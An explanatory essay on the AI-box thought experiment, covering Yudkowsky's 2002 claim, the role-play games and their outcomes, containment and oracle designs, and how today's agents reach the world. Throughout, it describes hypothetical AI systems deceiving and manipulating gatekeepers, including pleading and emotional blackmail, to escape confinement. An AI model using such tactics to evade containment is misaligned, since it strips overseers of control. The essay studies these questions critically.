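# Could a Superintelligence Talk Its Way Out of a Box? The Assumptions Behind the Claim and How They Fit Today's AI

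## What exactly was claimed about an AI in a box?

An AI box is an isolated computer that runs an artificial intelligence and restricts its contact with the outside world. The idea comes from the debate about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. If engineers build such a system and cannot tell whether it will serve human interests, they might seal it off, study it, and give it wider access only once they trust it. According to the definition on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of this debate, boxing involves keeping the AI both from acting on the world directly and from convincing somebody to let it out.

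In 2002 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence able only to exchange text with a human gatekeeper, who has the power to release it, would probably persuade that person to do so. Release here means voluntarily giving the AI unrestricted contact with the world. Whether an AI could escape directly, without persuading anyone, is a matter of computer security.

No AI at the time was a candidate for the box, so the people who argued about it had to imagine one. The systems of 2026 developed differently from what they imagined. Today's chatbots are built on language models, which are AIs that developers train on large amounts of human text to produce text. An agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a browser or a code runner, and works through many steps on its own. Engineers often run agents in a sandbox, a software environment that limits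 what a program can reach. The sandbox is the closest thing today to the box.

### The dialogue of 2002

Most readers learned of the claim through a short dialogue that Yudkowsky (2002) posted in *AI-Box Experiments* on 6 July to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The same dialogue opens his web page of rules for acting out the situation.

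Person1 proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communication line to its programmers, "until we were convinced it was safe". Person2 grants that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but says a "transhuman AI", the page's term for a superintelligence, would convince them to let it out. Person1 cannot see how it could make him do that against his will. "It would make you want to let it out," Person2 answers, and adds that a mind faster and better than a human one "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Person1 insists that he can say no whatever the AI tells him. Person2 then offers to play the AI in a private chat, and to pay ten dollars if he fails to persuade Person1 to let him out.

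Person1 has changed his position, and neither speaker remarks on it. He began by planning to release the AI once he was satisfied that it was safe, but by the end he will refuse no matter what he hears. When a list member asked what the games could prove, Yudkowsky's reply of 7 July 2002, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, described the opponents he had in mind as people who would build an AI and keep it in "until it convinces us that it's Friendly", meaning well disposed towards humans. An AI that wants to leave need not break these people's resolve, since it only has to convince them that it is Friendly. A gatekeeper who will never open the box avoids this problem, but his AI can be at most an oracle, a boxed AI that may only answer questions.

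The verbs also grow stronger during the dialogue, from "convince" through "make you want" to "take over a human mind". The rules on Yudkowsky's page settle part of the ambiguity. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper "really, voluntarily" lets it out, so tricking someone into typing "You are out" in answer to another question does not count. The claim is therefore that the AI can make the gatekeeper want to release it.

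Person2 gives no example of what a boxed AI might say. The Alignment Forum entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists several: the AI might claim that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases, or it might predict a disaster, wait for it to happen, and then tell the gatekeeper that it could have prevented it. A more exotic suggestion is that the AI might threaten to torture millions of copies of the gatekeeper. Person2's argument does not depend on such examples. It rests on the gap in ability. If the AI is far cleverer than Person1, then Person1's failure to think of winning words is poor evidence that there are none. This is a good reply to an argument from imagination, but it does not show that the words exist. A beginner who faces a chess master cannot foresee the move that will beat him, but he knows that chess contains such moves. Nobody in the dialogue shows that there are words that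 would persuade a resolute person. Person2's claim therefore needs the qualifier "probably", which later retellings often drop.

### Where the idea came from and who took it up

Doubts about confinement are older than the dialogue. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) discussed a proposal by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. Drexler accepted that superhuman machines were coming and thought that people could use them safely by restricting them with rules or physical confinement and examining their results. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful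 advice" that would happen to set him free.

At that ratio a year inside the house takes about half a minute outside, so the prisoner has plenty of time to prepare every message. But his speed doesn't get him more information, because his masters still answer at their own pace. Vinge also assumed only a faster mind of human quality, which he called "weak superhumanity", whereas Person2 in 2002 assumes a mind that is better as well. The masters in Vinge's story act on advice whose effect they have not understood, and never decide to free anyone. The 2002 claim requires more of the AI, because under Yudkowsky's rules a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint of a machine that an AI could obviously use to get loose has still not released it.

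The announcements of the first two games, in March and July 2002, are in the archive of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and its dangers. Academic authors took up the question about a decade later. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers presented the persuasion argument in a philosophy journal, claiming that a sufficiently advanced AI in communication with people would get out if it wanted to. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) formally defined Chalmers's problem as the "AI Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, focused on the oracle, a boxed AI that only answers questions, and concluded that even an oracle is hard to control.

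Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates methods that limit what an AI can do from methods that shape what it is motivated to do, according to a summary on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Boxing is one of four limiting methods, along with incentive design, stunting (holding the system's abilities down) and tripwires. The gatekeeper was still the weak point. According to Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, Bostrom thought a superintelligence might find ways to trick "any human gatekeepers", and that human beings are not "secure systems". Person2 had used nearly the same phrase in 2002.

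### Three claims under one name

People who repeat the argument may mean any of the following:

- Some gatekeeper would give in. At least one person who might plausibly hold the job would release a superintelligence after talking to it.
- Any gatekeeper would give in, whoever it is and however firmly that person has resolved to refuse.
- Boxing fails as a safety strategy. People who rely on a box will not be safe.

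The sources differ on whether an AI could persuade some gatekeeper or any gatekeeper. LessWrong says the AI "could persuade someone", which is the claim about some gatekeeper. Popular Science uses "any" but softens it with "might". Yudkowsky writes of taking over "a human mind", which could mean either, although "Humans are not secure" sounds general. He also labels two different statements as the very strong claim under dispute. One is his own claim that a transhuman AI can take over a human mind by text, and the other is his opponents' statement that they cannot imagine how an AI could persuade them once they have made up their minds. These statements do not contradict each other, because whether people can imagine being persuaded does not determine whether an AI could persuade them.

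Yudkowsky extended the claim to strategy in a second message of 7 July 2002. A list member, Colin Hales, had doubted that an AI able to argue its way out would ever be put in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected others to propose a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory. In his view, no such proposal would matter if somebody had already shown that "the humans cannot keep the AI in the box". That condition is about humans in general, so demonstrating that one human failed would not meet it.

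Boxing can fail even if a superintelligence couldn't persuade every gatekeeper. Suppose that twenty laboratories each hold a superintelligence in a box. Nothing that any mind could write would persuade nineteen of the gatekeepers, but the twentieth gives in after a week. The claim that a superintelligence could persuade any gatekeeper is then false, but if one free superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, boxing has still failed. The risk is also high if all the gatekeepers are fairly reliable but none is impossible to persuade. If each has a one in twenty chance of yielding in a year, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty hold out is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. Boxing can even fail without any gatekeeper releasing the AI, if one of them sends a blueprint from the AI to a factory.

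A box could still be useful even if its gatekeeper can be persuaded, depending on what people use it for. Yampolskiy hoped only that his protocol "might delay" the harm while people benefited from the machine. IAI's *The AI containment problem* similarly argues that secure confinement is unlikely to last but may give researchers a little time. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, reports that the field regards boxing as a low-quality solution, but argues that it could stop some treacherous AIs if developers combine it with other measures. Bostrom was less hopeful, and Popular Science quotes him as saying that we cannot expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time", though he allowed that limiting a system's abilities could help early in its development. These writers agree that a box is not a permanent solution, but they disagree about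 whether it would delay a superintelligent AI at all. A few successful persuasions would not settle that, because the answer depends on how long a typical gatekeeper holds out.

### What the claim takes for granted

Four assumptions carry the argument, and they entered it at different points.

Person1 proposes the single channel himself, saying his hardware "can't affect the outside world in any way except through one communications channel". Person2 accepts the restriction and narrows it to a text-only terminal. This concession makes Person2's claim more striking, because he is saying the AI would win even without a voice, a face or hands.

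Person1's opening plan refers to "the original programmers" in the plural, not to a lone, trusted gatekeeper. Person2 introduces a single gatekeeper when he offers his wager ("You be the gatekeeper"), and Yudkowsky's rules define the role. The gatekeeper has "sole power over the decision" and the social right to make it, and by default knows the AI project intimately. The gatekeeper may not bring in a committee or talk to friends. The gatekeeper's authority and knowledge make the AI's task harder than it might be in a badly run laboratory, where a night janitor with a cellphone might let the AI out. Yudkowsky did not want to test that case. The ban on committees makes the AI's task easier, and he listed committees among the variants that others might try.

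Person2 insists that the adversary has superhuman ability ("This is a transhuman mind we're talking about") but gives no argument that it would want to leave. Both speakers assume that it would, and that it would plan and deceive to get out. In the game, the player is assigned the goal of getting out, and the rules remove the ethical limits that usually govern persuasion. Person2 also concedes at the start that a box might hold an AI duller than a human, which implies that his claim applies only above some level of intelligence. He does not say how far above human level that is.

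The assumption of privacy comes from the same wager. Person2 proposes, "We'll meet in a private chat channel," and the rules add that neither party may ever reveal more than the outcome unless both consent. Person1's plan for a real box doesn't require this. His programmers could have kept a transcript and shown it to colleagues before anyone let the AI out. Two of the four assumptions, in their strict form, therefore come from the design of a two-player game, and a real laboratory would have to choose to adopt them.

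Three further assumptions are seldom listed. The first is that there is only one AI. The dialogue and the rules include no second system that might read the first one's messages and warn the gatekeeper, and no rival laboratory with its own superintelligence.

The rules also treat release as a single, irreversible act, with no trial period and no return to the box. Partial access does not count as release, so a gatekeeper who grants "input-only access" to the Internet has not lost, even if a real AI could obviously escape that way. Yudkowsky does not argue that release is irreversible. The assumption follows from picturing a machine that nobody could recapture, and it gives the AI a large advantage, since persuading the gatekeeper once is enough to win.

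Finally, the gatekeeper has no independent way to check what the AI says. Under the rules, the person playing the AI provides the results of every test. If the gatekeeper tries out a cure for cancer, that player decides whether the patients live. If the gatekeeper inspects the source code, that player describes it. The stated reason is that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and manipulate the appearance of its thoughts. The gatekeeper may still answer that he does not care how the AI was built and will not let it out. But Person1's original plan was to wait until he was convinced that the AI was safe, which depended on having independent evidence.

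## What did the AI-box games test, and what did they show?

An AI-box game is a role-play in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. Yudkowsky played the first two games in 2002. The only conditions were that both players keep the conversation secret and talk for at least two hours. After the second game, he wrote the full protocol as a guide for future tests. In it, he reports that he had voluntarily followed the restrictions on the AI player in both games. His gatekeepers had not agreed to any such restrictions, and he wished he had thought to specify some.

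### Which player the rules favour

Some of the rules give the AI player advantages that a real laboratory could withhold. For example, the gatekeeper decides alone. He may invent friends and demand that the AI player answer their "advice", but he has no real friend there to tell him he sounds unlike himself if he begins to waver.

The gatekeeper must also keep talking for the agreed minimum time. He can't turn away from the terminal to listen to classical music, or arrange for the hardware to be destroyed at the first plea for freedom. Unless the AI player concedes, the AI cannot lose before the time is up. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can reply that the week has now passed. The rules therefore assume that nobody closes the channel and that the gatekeeper gets no real break between arguments, not even a night's sleep.

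The AI player supplies all test results, because otherwise a gatekeeper could win by demanding a real cure for cancer. The AI player also chooses the AI's history, so the gatekeeper can't object that the engineers designed it to kill people unless the AI player has said so. The gatekeeper cannot know whether the AI being portrayed is honest, and even a phone call outside the game to vouch for its honesty may be a tactic. The role therefore assumes a strategic adversary, as the 2002 dialogue did.

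Critics mostly object to the secrecy rule because it hides the evidence, but it probably also affects play. A gatekeeper who gives in never has to explain why to colleagues, and the next gatekeeper cannot study what beat the last one. In the discussion under Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), one of the two players thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. Another commenter said that a gatekeeper who expects publication has a strong incentive to hold out, because he won't want to be known as the sucker who let the AI out. A real gatekeeper whose employer kept transcripts would have the same incentive.

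Other rules make the task harder for the AI player than it would be for a real AI. The player may offer the gatekeeper anything within the story, but may not offer or threaten anything outside it, not even a hundred dollars after the game. The only real money the protocol allows is the "handicap", a sum the AI player pays if the gatekeeper doesn't let the AI out. A real AI might be able to offer the gatekeeper something real, such as a cure for a disease.

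Only a voluntary release counts. The gatekeeper may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, and may drop out of character. He settles any dispute about the rules, and he is the one who announces that he let the AI out. When a list member asked what would happen if the AI player lied about keeping to the protocol, Yudkowsky answered that nobody could cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting such consent "shows something in itself". His answer covers tricks played on the gatekeeper, but not a private arrangement between the two players.

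The largest handicap, which is not part of the rules, is that a human plays the superintelligence, at human typing speed and with a few hours to work in. Yudkowsky did not try to balance the two sides. When someone on the list thought of trying the idea in a role-playing group, Yudkowsky asked him to label the result as role-playing. He explained that players of such games want both sides to have a fair chance, whereas in the experiment it would have been "a fair answer" if the AI's side had none.

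### The games on record

The results of Yudkowsky's five games come from his *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). The rest of the table draws on the LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, Datawitch's account, and Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013). Most of the later players used pseudonyms.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Stake | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
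| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | AI player pays $10 if he fails | At least 2 hours | Released |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | AI player pays $20 if he fails | At least 2 hours | Released |
| Yudkowsky, three games by 2008 | Not named | Thousands of dollars, from the gatekeeper if he yields | At least 2 hours | Released once, then refused twice |
| Justin Corwin, 26 games | People he approached | Not given | No limit | Some releases, no count given |
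| Tuxedage, by January 2013 | Leotal | Not given | About 6 hours | Refused |
| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | Tuxedage | None reported | 1 hour 20 minutes of a possible 2 hours | AI player conceded |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | SoundLogic | Gatekeeper pays $20 to play and $40 more if he yields | About 2 hours | Released |
| Ra, 2024 | Datawitch | None | About 4 hours | Released |

Russell was a computer science student, according to The Manitoban's *The Singularity* (2014). McFadzean, whom Yudkowsky describes as better known in the community, had heard of Russell's defeat and replied that it wasn't a proof. In 2002, Yudkowsky said he would play only against people who advocated boxing and who said they could not imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them.

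He relaxed the policy for the next three games. People had begun to offer him sums such as $5,000 if he could talk them into releasing him. They seemed to him more curious than convinced, but he was tempted by the money and played after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won the first of these games and lost the other two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he "turned into" when he started to lose. By his own count, he won three of the five games. He linked to messages in the SL4 archive for the 2002 games, but in his account of the later three he named no gatekeeper who could confirm the results.

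Corwin's series would be the most informative if its results were clear. LessWrong Wiki notes that Corwin approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. It gives no exact results, stating only that both men won many times but not always. A commenter on Tuxedage's post, hairyfigment, described what was probably the same series from "extremely fallible memory". The commenter recalled that the gatekeepers came from outside the LessWrong community and that all of them released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian, who considered artificial intelligence immoral and refused to discuss the matter beyond a certain point. The commenter also recalled that the player had tried several kinds of AI, some of them honest, and that the unfriendly ones got out faster on average. If the commenter remembered correctly and the series was Corwin's, he won 25 games out of 26. That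 would be a far better record than anyone else's, but it is weak evidence because it depends on a memory the commenter distrusts.

The title of Tuxedage's post announces two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. As the gatekeeper, he persuaded the AI player, Fjoelsvider, to stay in the box. As the AI, he beat SoundLogic, who had won all his previous games as a gatekeeper. Tuxedage first researched SoundLogic's ethics, opinions on AI and style of reasoning. He then wrote a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail, and expected to have time for seven or eight. He wanted to argue too fast for SoundLogic to think, and he had changed the rules to make this easier. The gatekeeper had to read and answer what the AI wrote, and could not chat with others or browse the web during the game.

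SoundLogic's answers before and after the game are the closest thing to a measurement in this record. Beforehand, he gave Tuxedage a 1 percent chance of winning, or 10 percent after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games. He gave a superintelligent oracle a 30 percent chance of winning against him, and raised that to between 99 and 100 percent after he lost. When other readers asked whether he still thought releasing the AI had been right, he said after a fair bit of thought that he didn't, and suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "phase" in him. If that description is accurate, the persuasion was temporary, but it was enough to win because the rules treat release as irreversible.

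Tuxedage's record in the AI's role was less impressive than this win suggests. He had already lost to Leotal, and another of his posts, dated 27 September 2013, is titled *I played the AI Box Experiment again! (and lost both games)*. If he played the AI in both of those games, he won once in four attempts.

Datawitch, a software engineer, at first dismissed Ra's proposal to play because losing seemed impossible. The two live together, and they played by typing to each other from separate rooms. Contrary to the standard rules, they had no stake and didn't announce the game publicly beforehand, though Datawitch told a few friends. The game lasted well over two hours, and by the end Datawitch felt as if it had been "a social marathon". After losing, Datawitch believed that people are much more able to persuade one another than it had seemed, and that other people could probably do what Ra did.

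The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* gives the AI player's success rate as about half. That fits the nine reported games whose roles and results are clear, of which the AI player won five. But people are more likely to write up a surprising result than an expected one. The nine games exclude SoundLogic's earlier victories as gatekeeper, and two people who commented on Datawitch's post said they had also won as gatekeepers, one of them "with ease". One suspected that others like them had not bothered to report their wins. Adding ten unreported gatekeeper wins would lower the AI player's success rate from five in nine to five in nineteen, or 26 percent. Tuxedage, who knew the players of his day, thought that gatekeepers win by default and that a gatekeeper's loss is a statistical anomaly.

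### What three wins in five can tell

Suppose that Yudkowsky has the same chance *p* of winning every game, and that the games are independent. An exact 95 percent interval then contains every value of *p* that five games with three wins do not make implausible. Its lower end is the value at which three or more wins would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025

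The solution is about 0.147. The upper end is the value at which three or fewer wins would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) − *p*⁵ = 0.025

This gives about 0.947. The record is therefore compatible with a player who wins anywhere from one game in seven to nearly all of them.

The data don't support even this range, because it rests on doubtful assumptions. The gatekeepers were not a random sample of people who might guard an AI. The stakes changed after the second game, and Yudkowsky stopped after two defeats in a row instead of fixing the number of games in advance. Higher stakes may have made it harder for him to win, but five games are too few to show it. He won both low-stakes games and only one of the three in which the gatekeepers had thousands of dollars to lose, but if three wins fall at random among five games, the first two games will both be wins three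 times in ten.

Yudkowsky sometimes called the game an experiment, but he wrote on the protocol page that the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether anecdotes are better than nothing. The games may still have had a large effect. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on a containment report from the think tank RAND, suggests that they helped convince the early AI safety community that constraining a superintelligence was a dead end.

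### The dispute over what the games prove

The protocol allows the gatekeeper to just say no, which is the first response many people think of. One reader on the Something Awful forums thought he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. The protocol requires more attention than that, but Tuxedage complained that under the standard rules a gatekeeper could answer every message with "k". Someone who cares only about winning can therefore almost certainly win by refusing throughout, and the gatekeepers who lost either did not do this or stopped doing it along the way.

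Yudkowsky replied that people who can't imagine a winning argument may still be persuaded by one. The games support him. Datawitch and SoundLogic both made confident predictions about their own behaviour, and both were wrong. So at least some people who feel certain they would refuse are mistaken, and some gatekeepers would yield. The games don't support the stronger claim that every gatekeeper would yield, since two people held out against Yudkowsky with large sums at stake. A superintelligence might have persuaded those two, but no game between humans could establish that.

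A second dispute is about the pretence. One commenter told Datawitch that a player who knows no dangerous AI is involved can learn little from the game about how he would behave if one were. This is a serious objection, though the pretence also works against the AI player. The gatekeeper has no catastrophe to fear, but the AI's promises aren't real either, and he can protect his money or his pride by refusing. Datawitch replied that the game is easier for the gatekeeper than the real situation would be, because he has to hold out for two hours rather than as a full-time job, the AI cannot copy itself to another computer, and his opponent isn't superintelligent. Datawitch argued that if AI players can win under these handicaps, that is at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could.

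Whether this inference works depends on why the gatekeepers gave in. If Tuxedage broke SoundLogic's resistance with rapid arguments fitted to his personality, then a faster and better-informed mind should do it more reliably. But a gatekeeper might also yield because he is tired and knows nothing bad will happen, or because he wants the public to take AI risk more seriously. A real gatekeeper would not have these reasons, and a smarter AI would not create them. Tuxedage's account of his preparation supports the first explanation for one game. For Yudkowsky's three wins, we have only his statement that he used no "super-clever special trick", bribed nobody and did it "the hard way".

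Some sceptics offered to bet money on the gatekeeper. One commenter under Datawitch's post offered to play the role against anyone at ten to one, staking at least $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000. At those odds, an AI player would profit on average by winning more than one game in eleven, or about 9 percent. A second commenter offered similar odds. A third declined to compete because he expected to lose, but guessed that a winning strategy would resemble an investment pitch, since that is what usually persuades people to part with that much money.

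An anonymous LessWrong post, *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), criticized the game's rules. It argued that if the AI player can declare that he has produced a cure for cancer, he can also declare that he has produced a text that makes this particular gatekeeper open the box, which would end the game in seconds. A commenter, Oscar_Cunningham, replied that the AI should be able to produce only what both players agree it could. The protocol also lets the gatekeeper ignore what the AI player declares, since only the gatekeeper's own decision counts. The post's second objection is harder to answer. It objected that nobody had defined "transhuman", and that one mind can exceed another without being able to control it. Humans are far cleverer than cats, but it is doubtful that a human could take over a cat's mind through any sort of terminal. Because every AI player was human, the games cannot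 settle how much extra intelligence would help.

The choice of players is another reason to doubt the results. Apart from Corwin's, the games mostly involved people from a small community that enjoys unusual arguments and tries to act on them. A commenter on Tuxedage's post wondered whether people in this community release the AI because they are too capable of taking arguments seriously, a problem he thought the general population mostly didn't have. Another argued that they habitually weight each scary possibility the AI player mentions by a rough probability, add up the results and so talk themselves into opening the box, whereas a reasonable outsider would ignore the calculation. The winners also knew a good deal about their opponents. Tuxedage said that the share of his arguments tailored to SoundLogic was "high", and Ra shared a home with Datawitch. Datawitch replied that an AI might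 know as much if it could read every chat in which its gatekeeper had confided in a friend. That is possible, but only if somebody gave the boxed AI such material.

The longest argument is about secrecy. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that he did not want readers to go through a transcript and conclude that they would have resisted. If they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, he wrote, they will find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. This makes some sense, because a reader unmoved by one tactic forgets that the AI player would have chosen a different one against him. But secrecy also stops readers from telling a strong argument from a weak one, or a real surrender from a staged one. The 2011 post suggested that an AI player might threaten the gatekeeper's family in real life. A commenter pointed out that the protocol forbids this, but another replied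 that he could not be convinced of what was in the chat until he saw it. A third thought that even a log might not help, because the players could forge it.

Several people proposed ways to check the games without exposing the players. Hal Finney, a member of the Extropians list, suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firmly he was committed. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and promised to suggest it next time, though his account of the three later games mentions no such questioning. A commenter on Datawitch's post wanted a trusted third party to read the log and report only whether the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper, and whether the gatekeeper had let the AI out to publicize AI risk. Tuxedage had already done something similar by letting Leotal, his earlier opponent, read the log of his game against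 SoundLogic. Leotal confirmed that both players had followed the rules, which makes that game the best attested win by an AI player in the record, although Leotal belonged to the same small circle as the players.

Another solution would be an ordinary scientific study. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a forum for the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, a scientist posting as gambler1650 asked why anyone should believe that the games had happened at all. Arenamontanus, who knew some of the people involved, vouched for their sincerity but agreed that somebody should run the test properly and publish it in a peer-reviewed journal, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. He would have dropped the secrecy and redacted only what was too sensitive. He also wanted to know whether an AI player could win against a group, after a colleague pointed out that prisoners presumably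 often argue for their release but very few get free that way. He doubted that such a study would happen soon because, he said, the people best placed to run it had already convinced themselves and preferred to work on other problems.

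## Do today's models reach the world only through text?

In the 2002 dialogue and the games that followed it, the AI could only type. Confining a machine starts with cutting its connections, but the early writers on boxing kept one because a machine with none would be useless to them. Much of their work went into making that connection as narrow as possible.

### Why the box had a channel at all

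In 2010 Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof simulated world for an AI was impossible, or at least pointless. Researchers would want to watch the AI before deciding whether to give it access to our world, but watching it lets information out, and an AI that nobody may watch can't affect anyone. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages of AI, because they were almost certainly safer than giving the machine a body.

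He also wanted to stop information from leaking in. A superintelligence with access to human texts could work out how its watchers think, and then behave in whatever way would get them to release it. Today's language models don't meet this condition, because they learn from human writing before anyone talks to them.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) tried to prove the claim in their title, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always correctly determines whether a program *R* with input *D* will hurt anyone. If Harm existed, one could take any program *T* with input *I* and write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. The new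 program does harm exactly when *T* finishes, so Harm could be used to determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs, so Harm cannot exist.

The theorem covers less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about the particular program in the box. It also depends on the second half of the definition, which requires the strategy to let harmless actions through, because a strategy that blocks everything doesn't have to calculate anything. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that complete isolation is an option, but say it would give up the enormous benefits people hope for.

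Other researchers looked for a channel narrow enough to be safe but still of some use. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, discussed containers for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. They cited Yudkowsky's games and two reported replications as a sign that a clever AGI might talk an operator into releasing it. They therefore concluded that researchers should not let an untrusted AGI past some level of intelligence hold a two-way conversation at all. At a higher level, they added, researchers should handle even its log files with great care.

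They recognized that limiting an AGI to answering a few multiple-choice questions would keep it from talking its way out, but would also make it much less useful and much harder to develop and study. They therefore sorted containment measures by the burden each places on developers. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a new software library, medium ones noticeably slow the work or the system, and heavy ones severely hinder it. They thought nothing beyond light containment was necessary or likely to catch on for the AI research of 2016.

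### An oracle with nothing to gain from persuasion

While Babcock and his co-authors wanted to take away the AI's opportunity to persuade, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) tried to take away its reason to. The paper starts from the pessimistic assumption that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually lead people to release it. Release would bring the oracle the highest possible reward, so an intelligent oracle will give that answer.

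Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, changes what the oracle earns. It works as follows:

1. People ask about a quantity that they will be able to measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers with a number *o*, which nobody reads yet.
3. With a small probability *p*, a random event called an erasure occurs.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down at once. Only then do people read the answer.
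5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value *F*, compares it with *o*, and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

The reward in the last step could be −(*F* − *o*)², which is zero for a perfect answer and falls as the error grows. Let *m* be the mean of *F* in the cases where an erasure occurs, and *v* its variance. The oracle's expected reward is then

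−*p*[*v* + (*m* − *o*)²]

Nobody reads the answer in those cases, so the answer cannot influence *m* or *v*. The oracle can change only *o*, and it does best by setting *o* equal to *m*, its honest expectation. An argument for release would gain the oracle nothing, because people would read it only after the oracle had received its zero and shut down.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts a world in which nobody saw its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number *i* earned 26 − *i*. If the forecast was published, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. So if the network forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6, publishing the forecast raised the company's profit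 to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only for the forecasts that nobody saw.

The method also works only for questions that people would settle by measurement even if the oracle's answer were erased before anyone read it. For example, an oracle can predict whether a medical treatment is effective only if doctors will test the treatment in the cases where nobody reads the oracle's answer. And the oracle must be unable to tamper with the automatic scorer.

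Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list that its users consider safe. The users may also limit the answer to a length they think is too short for a dangerous message. A five-bit limit, for example, allows 32 possible answers. Users who need one answer out of 1,024 might be tempted to get five bits from each of two oracles, but the combined answer could be dangerous even if each half is harmless. Either design would make a strange commercial product, because a chatbot's customers expect to ask almost anything and get pages of prose in reply.

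### Whether Alice needs persuading

Yudkowsky's current case against boxing rests more on people's need to use the AI than on its ability to persuade them. He and Nate Soares make this case in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and describe it as their answer to the sceptics of fifteen years ago. They begin with an AI whose computers are buried under a dozen metres of concrete, with nobody going near them, and call it "safe, but useless". People want a superintelligence for the cures and inventions that no human could produce, so somebody has to receive its output and act on it.

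Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI may talk to only one person, Alice. To get a miraculous technology out of it, she will almost certainly have to carry out many steps she does not fully understand, building things that no human could build alone. The AI then acts on the world through her. Their point is that people lose the safety of the box as soon as they let the AI affect the world in order to benefit from it. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper, but they complain that readers mistake this for their point.

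They are right that the argument doesn't need the kind of persuasion used in the 2002 AI-box game. Nobody has to change Alice's mind, because she asked for the plan and intends to carry it out. She also never releases the AI, so she would have won under the game's rules. Vinge's prisoner exploits the same weakness when he gets free by giving his masters advice they don't understand.

The argument does depend on Alice trusting the AI. If the AI wants something she would object to, it has to hide this in the plan, and she has to believe the plan does only what the AI claims. Deceiving her this way is still easier than what Person2 promised to do, because Person1 had resolved to refuse whatever he heard, whereas Alice will cooperate until she notices something is wrong.

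The weakest step is the claim that Alice cannot check what she is doing. How much safety she loses depends on what she asks for, because some answers are far easier to check than to find. If the AI finds the factors of an enormous number, Alice can multiply them, and a simple program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line. In such cases she gets something valuable and gives up very little safety, so the choice between a useless AI and an unsafe one is less stark than If Anyone Builds It suggests. The argument is much stronger for inventions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare verifying one to understanding a machine from an advanced alien race that has a powerful incentive to trick you. A clinical trial might show that a drug shrinks tumours, but a hostile designer could make the harm appear after the trial ends.

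### What a chatbot reaches and what an agent reaches

A chatbot without tools still fits the old picture fairly well. It receives and returns text, and nothing else happens until a person acts on the reply. A programmer who copies code from the reply into a company's software without reading it is in Alice's position.

An agent doesn't have to wait for Alice to carry out its instructions, because its tools do that. With a browser, it can read websites, fill in forms and open accounts. With a code runner, it can write a program and run it immediately, with whatever network access the sandbox allows. With email access, it can write to strangers, and could try to persuade people who don't know they are guarding anything.

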